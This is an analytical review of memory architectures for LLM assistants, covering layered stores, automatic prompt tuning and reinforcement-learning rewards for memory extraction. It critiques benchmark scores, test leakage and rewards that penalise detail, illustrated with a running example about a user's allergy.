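| Memories used | Tokens | Single-hop (%) | Multi-hop (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts only | 1,853 | 87.0 | 80.1 | 83.3 |
| Facts and summaries of segments | 4,467 | 88.0 | 76.2 | 83.8 |
| Original segments only | 6,624 | 90.3 | 78.0 | 85.1 |
| Facts and original segments | 8,499 | 91.8 | 78.7 | 86.3 |

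Adding the original segments to the facts raised accuracy by 3.0 points and more than quadrupled the tokens. Adding summaries instead raised it by only half a point, so the original wording seems to matter more than having extra context. On multi-hop questions, the facts alone worked best, probably because the reader had less text to search through.

Microsoft advertises that Memora uses up to 98% fewer tokens than the full history. This matches its result on LongMemEval, where it used about 2,900 tokens instead of 115,000. But it used 8,499 tokens to get its best LoCoMo score, around 40% of a conversation.

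The best scores also required a model to direct the search by rewriting the query, following cues or stopping. This raised LoCoMo accuracy from 84.9% to 86.3%, but also raised the average answer time from 1.1 to 5.7 seconds.

### Opening more detail when a question needs it

TriMem always gives the reader the dialogue behind the facts it retrieves, even when the facts are enough. Fu, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *APDMem*, let an agent decide how much detail to open. Their system has four layers for each session:

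- summaries with keywords, which the agent searches first
- key facts about the user
- notes on each turn
- the original messages

At first, only the summaries and messages exist. A model writes the other two layers when the agent first requests them, and the system stores them for later questions. The agent can also split a question into parts, convert relative dates, and check its findings for gaps.

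In one test question, a user asks for the name of an Orlando dessert shop that sells giant milkshakes. The agent uses the summaries to find the right session. The key facts cover the topic, but neither they nor the notes include the name. The agent then searches the original messages and finds "Sugar Factory at Icon Park".

With GPT-4.1, APDMem answered 87.8% of LongMemEval-S questions correctly after opening an average of 3.7 of about 48 sessions. When the agent opened a session, it stopped at the key facts 73.7% of the time and went on to the original messages 20.2% of the time. For questions about the assistant's own statements, it went on to the original messages 40.7% of the time.

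Fu and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Accuracy fell to 82.6% without the original messages, 84.6% without the key facts and 87.4% without the notes, so the notes added almost nothing. When the system retrieved all the layers in one search, without an agent directing the search, accuracy was 83.2%. A simple search over the original messages alone scored 77.0%.

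The system still needed a lot of computation, even though it opened few sessions. In a separate test with GPT-4o-mini, building the summaries took 145,400 tokens per history, and each question took another 124,300 tokens and 37.7 seconds. Either step alone used more tokens than the history itself, which has about 115,000. Each question in this benchmark has its own history, so the system could never reuse facts and notes from earlier questions, as a personal assistant could.

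The method also relies on the agent to recognise that a record is incomplete. In the dessert shop example, this was easy because the name was plainly missing. If the key facts include "Priya has a peanut allergy", the agent may see no reason to check the original before answering the question about the fryer. TriMem is safer here because it follows the link every time. An assistant could combine the two by always opening the original for health and safety matters and letting the agent decide about the rest.

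*JustMem* (2026) also separates finding the evidence from deciding how much of it to read. It was tested on 401 LoCoMo-Plus questions about constraints that a speaker had only implied, as in Priya's dinner booking. It scored 62.6%, compared with 31.7% for MemOS, the next best system. The result is promising, but JustMem still failed more than a third of the questions.

### The cost of extra layers

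The original text takes up little space, roughly 4 megabytes for a history of 1 million tokens at about four characters per token. Embeddings can take up much more. An embedding of 1,536 four-byte numbers needs about 6 kilobytes. If Mem0 creates 651 records for a conversation of about 20,000 tokens, it would create around 33,000 for 1 million tokens, and their embeddings would fill about 200 megabytes. A system that reaches the dialogue through links doesn't need separate embeddings for it.

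Building the layers can take far more computing resources than storing them, depending on the design. In tests for *RippleMem* (2026), Zep took almost an hour to build a store from one LoCoMo dialogue and processed an average of 6.0 million tokens, about 300 times the dialogue's length. Mem0's graph version used 4.2 million tokens. RippleMem, which also links its memories in a graph, needed about 87,000 tokens and two minutes, and it answered more questions correctly (87.1%, compared with 76.7% for Zep and 66.0% for Mem0). A system can therefore link records without heavy processing if it doesn't keep reprocessing what it has already stored.

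Records in different layers can also contradict one another. In *Eywa*, Joshi (2026) proposes that the original text should take precedence over anything a model derives from it. Eywa saves each message before extracting facts, links every fact to its source, and checks exact values such as dates, names and amounts against the source's wording. If a fact dated Tomas's injury to 9 May, the system could work out from Priya's message that the date should be 8 May.

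This rule isn't enough when facts change. After August, the store contains Priya's statement that she lives in Porto, an extracted fact that places her in Ghent, and perhaps a profile that the system hasn't yet updated. Preferring the original text would bring back the old address. The dialogue shows what Priya said, but the system needs dates to determine what is still true. It should pass those dates to the reader along with any old message, since outdated statements can mislead a model even when the current one is beside them. Joshi also points out that a source link shows only that somebody said something, so it doesn't help if Priya was mistaken.

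Extra layers make forgetting harder too. If Priya asks the assistant to forget her allergy, it has to delete the original message, the extracted fact, the profile sentence, and any summaries or search labels that mention the allergy. If it deletes only the fact and the profile sentence, the next rebuild from the dialogue will put them back.

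## Teaching the extractor what to keep

In most memory systems, developers write the extractor's prompt by hand, choosing what to keep by guessing at future questions. The alternative is to use wrong answers to improve the extractor, either by rewriting its prompt or by training the model.

### Why a single write is hard to judge

When the assistant records in March that Priya is allergic to peanuts, "even in traces", it can't yet tell whether the last three words are worth keeping. No request depends on them until a booking in October. A busy assistant would have made hundreds of other writes by then, and if the booking goes wrong, the fault could lie with any of them, with the search, or with the model that reads the retrieved records. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Mem-T* (2026) adds that a given record is irrelevant to most questions, so most answers don't help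 determine whether it was worth writing.

In principle, the value of a record is the difference it makes to later answers:

value = expected score with the record − expected score without it

A developer could estimate this by deleting each record in turn and answering every question again. With 500 records and 150 questions, that takes 75,000 answers for one conversation. The estimate can also mislead. If the store contains Priya's allergy twice, deleting either copy changes nothing, so both look worthless. Practical methods use signals that take less computation.

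### Rewriting prompts from written criticism

Neural networks normally learn from a gradient, a list of numbers that shows how to change each weight to reduce the error. A method called TextGrad instead uses one model's written criticism of the results to guide a rewrite of the prompt. The weights stay the same, so the method also works with models that a developer can't retrain.

TriMem uses TextGrad to improve its extraction and profile prompts. Each round has four steps:

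1. The system builds a store with the current prompts and answers questions whose correct answers are known.
2. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both prompts and a file with each question, the system's answer, the reference answer and the scores.
3. Claude looks for patterns in the failures. A lost detail points to the extraction prompt, and a failure to form an overall judgement about a person points to the profile prompt. It skips unclear cases.
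4. Claude adds a few rules or examples, and the next round starts with the new prompts.

Some of the resulting rules require the model to convert relative dates, keep separate facts apart, and preserve the exact adjectives people use about each other.

According to the instructions, the results file contains neither the stored records nor the search results, so Claude might respond to a retrieval error by adding an extraction rule.

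The researchers tuned the prompts on two of LoCoMo's ten conversations, using Qwen3-8B, and then reused them on the remaining conversations and with other models and benchmarks. Performance improved over four rounds and fell in the fifth, perhaps because the prompts had become too detailed for the model to follow.

*Rethinking How to Remember* concludes that the prompts didn't overfit the two tuning conversations, because TriMem also beat other systems on the remaining eight. But TriMem's links and profiles contribute to that lead, so the comparison doesn't test the prompts alone. Some of the examples in the prompts are also suspiciously specific. The extraction prompt includes a park in northern Minnesota that the model should identify as Voyageurs National Park. The answering prompt has an example in which James supports Liverpool and John supports Manchester City. James and John are the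 speakers in a LoCoMo conversation that doesn't appear to be one of the two used for tuning. If that is right, test material reached the prompts, and the other eight conversations weren't a clean test.

The extraction prompt also tells the model to name health conditions that symptoms imply. In its example, frequent overeating and weight gain become "obesity risk". Such guesses can improve scores on open-domain questions, but the same rule could lead the model to record that Priya has coeliac disease because she was concerned about a restaurant kitchen.

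### Tuning the search instead

Liu and colleagues' system, EvolveMem, also learns from a log of failures, but it mainly changes how it searches and answers. Its log records which sources the search returned, so the diagnosing model has more evidence about where an answer went wrong. EvolveMem undoes a change that lowers the score by more than a set amount and tries random changes when progress stalls.

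EvolveMem started with a keyword search that retrieved five records, and scored an F1 of 30.5 on LoCoMo. After seven rounds it reached 54.3, compared with 43.2 for SimpleMem, the best of the other systems. About two thirds of the gain came in the last two rounds, which mostly changed the answers' style, added a second model call to check the answers, and adjusted how much text the reader received.

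When Liu and colleagues replaced the diagnosing model with random changes, F1 fell to 44.7, which suggests that analysing the failures helps. Yet removing self-evolution lowered F1 only to 52.3. These two results are hard to reconcile with a gain of 23.8 points from self-evolution, unless the version without it kept settings that self-evolution had already found.

EvolveMem also appears to have used the same 1,986 questions for tuning and for the final score, so its 54.3 may be a poor guide to performance on new conversations. Its answering prompt for the adversarial questions warns that a question may swap people's names, and forbids the answer "not specified". A system that followed this prompt would attribute Tomas's marathon to Priya instead of declining to answer. EvolveMem had an F1 score of 93.6 on these questions, so the scoring apparently rewarded the wrong behaviour.

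### One prompt for different kinds of conversation

An extraction prompt tuned on personal chat may not work well for other tasks. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving LLM Memory Extraction Across Heterogeneous Tasks*, tested this with 18 datasets covering personal conversations, problem solving and agent tasks. One model extracts memories from a conversation, and another receives them directly, without a search step, when it answers a related question, so the test measures extraction alone.

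They also propose CluE, in which a model describes what each training example requires the extractor to keep and groups similar examples. The model then analyses the failures in each group separately and combines the lessons into one prompt, so that lessons from one kind of task don't overwrite those from another. GEPA, ACE and MemEvolve are earlier methods for improving prompts automatically.

The table shows average scores as percentages, with Qwen3-32B in every role. All four automatic methods started from the basic prompt and had 330 training examples, none of them from LongMemEval.

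| Extraction prompt | Personal | Problem solving | Agent tasks | All three | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 34.15 | 46.52 | 30.36 | 37.84 | 20.45 |
| Basic prompt | 58.76 | 48.76 | 32.46 | 46.00 | 46.02 |
| Mem0's prompt | 73.31 | 45.97 | 31.62 | 48.48 | Not given |
| GEPA | 56.59 | 50.05 | 37.23 | 47.52 | 35.06 |
| ACE | 53.73 | 51.04 | 33.49 | 45.91 | 29.71 |
| MemEvolve | 63.67 | 49.49 | 30.92 | 47.08 | 56.82 |
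| CluE | 65.72 | 51.85 | 35.24 | 50.01 | 63.07 |

CluE had the best overall average and the best result on LongMemEval. GEPA and ACE scored much lower on LongMemEval than the basic prompt, so automatic tuning can harm performance on material outside the training set. GEPA used only five examples per update, and its final prompt was full of details from one household simulation.

For an assistant like Priya's, though, the best prompt in the table is Mem0's hand-written one, which beat CluE by 7.6 points on personal conversations. Even when CluE started from a better prompt, it reached only 70.67%. A better model helped as much as a better prompt. With Gemini 3 Flash as the extractor, the basic prompt averaged 50.46%, slightly more than CluE achieved with Qwen. Running CluE with Gemini raised the average to 51.98% but lowered the score on agent tasks.

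### Training the model with rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights. At each step, the state is the next piece of dialogue and the current store. The model's action is to write facts and choose whether to insert, update or delete records. The reward depends on how well a reader later answers questions from the store.

Many of these systems use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt's reward *r* becomes an advantage:

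*A* = (*r* − *μ*) / *σ*

Here *μ* is the average reward of the group and *σ* is its standard deviation. If four attempts receive rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, *μ* is 0.5 and *σ* is about 0.22. The best attempt gets an advantage of 1.34 and the worst gets −1.34. Training makes the choices in the best attempt more likely and those in the worst less likely.

This comparison is fair only if the attempts faced the same task, which they don't once their memories differ. Suppose one attempt records Priya's allergy in March and another misses it. In July, both record the refused dinner in the same words. Only the first attempt can answer a question that needs both facts, so training will treat its July record as good and the other attempt's identical record as bad.

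### Memory-R2's fairer comparison

Yan, Bahloul and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-R2*, address this problem by making some attempts start from the same store. One Qwen2.5-7B model plays two roles under different prompts: an extractor writes facts, and a manager decides how to change the store. Training combines two kinds of comparison:

- **Whole conversations:** the model processes the conversation 16 times. For each session, the reward depends on the questions whose evidence lies in that session, answered from the final store.
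- **Single sessions:** about half of the sessions get a second look. The system restores the store from just before the session, has the model process that session four times, and tests each result immediately.

The four repeats start from the same store, so earlier mistakes can't affect their ranking. The method still compares whole conversations because the repeats can't show whether a later session will overwrite a good record.

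For both kinds, the reward is

*R* = F1 − 0.3 × *C*

where *C* is the amount by which the store exceeds a length limit, divided by the length of the dialogue so far. The method needs a label showing which session contains the evidence for each question. LoCoMo provides these labels, but a user's own conversations don't.

Yan and colleagues trained the model on two LoCoMo conversations with 328 questions, used a third conversation to choose the best version, and tested it on the other seven. Training began with the first 8 sessions of each conversation, then extended to 16 and 32. The table shows the main results, and every system in it uses Qwen2.5-7B as the base model.

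| System | F1 | Judged correct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Mem0, untrained | 30.61 | 53.30 |
| MemAgent | 40.72 | 71.52 |
| Memory-R1 | 43.14 | 61.51 |
| Memory-R2 | 50.60 | 80.99 |

The figures for Mem0 and Memory-R1 come from the earlier *Memory-R1* paper, so the test conditions may differ. The scoring was also generous, because the judge was instructed to accept any answer that touched on the right topic or date.

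A second set of experiments, with the larger GPT-OSS-120B as the reader, shows which parts of the training mattered. The last column gives the share of evidence turns that no stored record cited.

| Training | F1 | Evidence missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete method | 49.67 | 6.72 |
| Standard GRPO, no repeated sessions | 46.62 | 10.20 |
| All 32 sessions from the start | 24.12 | 46.50 |
| Manager only | 45.34 | 16.10 |
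| Extractor only | 28.30 | 56.50 |

The fairer comparison added about three points, while starting with short conversations made a difference of more than 25. In Yan and colleagues' results, the untrained model scored 30.6. Training only the manager raised this to 45.3, and training only the extractor didn't raise it at all. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from learning how to edit the store, and training the extractor helped only when the manager was trained too. Yan and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that extraction suffers more than management when it goes untrained.

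The measure of missing evidence also doesn't detect dropped qualifiers. If the store contains "Priya has a peanut allergy" with a link to the right message, that message counts as kept, even if the record omits a qualifier. The prompts limit each record to 20 words. They also prohibit storing diagnoses, which, read strictly, might exclude her allergy altogether.

### Other ways to share the credit

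*Mem-α* (Wang, Takanobu et al., 2025) uses a simpler reward. After the model processes the whole history, a reader answers questions from the store, and every step receives the same credit for the result. A useless write therefore gets as much credit for a correct answer as the write that made the answer possible. Each step also gets its own reward for valid commands and for content that suits the chosen type of memory. All steps share a further reward for keeping the store short.

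*MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu et al., 2026) gives the extractor feedback after each session. A stronger model writes questions about the session and its links to earlier memories, and a reader answers them from the new store. The store holds four types of memory, such as events and facts about people. Training makes larger updates for the type that the reader's searches return most often. Frequent retrieval is only a rough sign of usefulness, because the count includes searches that led to wrong answers.

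| System | Questions that supply the reward | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mem-α | Asked after the whole history | 562 examples of up to 30,000 tokens |
| MemBuilder | Written for each session and asked after it | 100 LongMemEval histories, half of them for imitating Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
| Memory-R2 | Benchmark questions, grouped by the session with the evidence | Two LoCoMo conversations |

When a search leads to a correct answer, *Mem-T* gives credit to the records the search used and trains the model to write more records like them. A record gets no credit if no training question needs it, even if it might be important to the user.

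### Does the training carry over?

MemBuilder provides good evidence of transfer to other dialogues. Shen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model only on LongMemEval's chats with an assistant, and it scored 84.23% on LoCoMo's conversations between two people. They report that this was higher than the score with a memory store built by Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which the smaller model had learned to imitate. Claude also answered the questions in this test, so the score isn't comparable with Memory-R2's.

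Memory-R2 improved on its untrained base model in four tests outside LoCoMo. On the version of LongMemEval that contains only the evidence sessions, F1 rose from 27.88 to 50.60. The 50.60 figure is identical to the system's main LoCoMo score, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. The trained memory also raised F1 on LoCoMo from 26.4 to 45.2 when the reader was a Qwen2.5-7B model that had played no part in training. The gain with a 3-billion-parameter model, from 10.3 to 46.8, shows that the training method works at another model size, but it doesn't show that what a trained extractor has learned transfers to another model.

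Mem-α still worked on histories of more than 400,000 tokens, over 13 times the length of its training examples. Its training covered stories, documents and classification tasks as well as conversations, but left out contradictory information because Wang and colleagues found no realistic benchmark for it. The model was therefore not specifically trained to handle a change like Priya's move to Ghent.

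The evidence for EvolveMem is weaker. Its settings tuned on LoCoMo scored 54.3% on MemBench, a multiple-choice test. Liu and colleagues call this effective transfer, but they give no MemBench score for the original settings, and a baseline called RecentMemory scored 57.1% in their main comparison. Further tuning on MemBench raised the score to 79.2%, compared with 67.9% for tuning from scratch, so the LoCoMo settings may at least have been a useful starting point.

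### Details that no training question needs

Most of these tests use direct questions about invented histories. An extractor can do well on new conversations like these because it has learned what the questions usually cover, such as names, dates and places. A good score doesn't show that it will keep a passing remark that matters only when someone books a restaurant.

Memory-R2's reward can even discourage useful detail. Suppose a training question asks what Priya is allergic to, and the reference answer is "peanuts". The reply "peanuts" gets an F1 score of 1, but "peanuts, even in traces" gets 0.4 because only one of its four words matches. A store that leads the reader to give the safer, more detailed answer therefore gets a lower reward.

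A length penalty adds to the pressure to cut words. If several attempts answer all the training questions equally well, but one store is a few more words over the limit because it includes "even in traces", the extra penalty is tiny. But GRPO divides reward differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is also tiny when the rewards are nearly equal, so the penalty can still produce a strong signal to drop those words.

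Questions written for each session, as in MemBuilder, should cover more of the dialogue than a benchmark's questions. But the model that writes them has to predict what will matter, just as a developer does when writing a prompt. If its questions cover only what Priya is allergic to, training won't teach the extractor to keep the detail about traces.

A developer could check for this problem by running the extractor on HaluMem before and after training. If question accuracy rose but the extractor found a smaller share of the reference facts, that would suggest it had overfit to the test.
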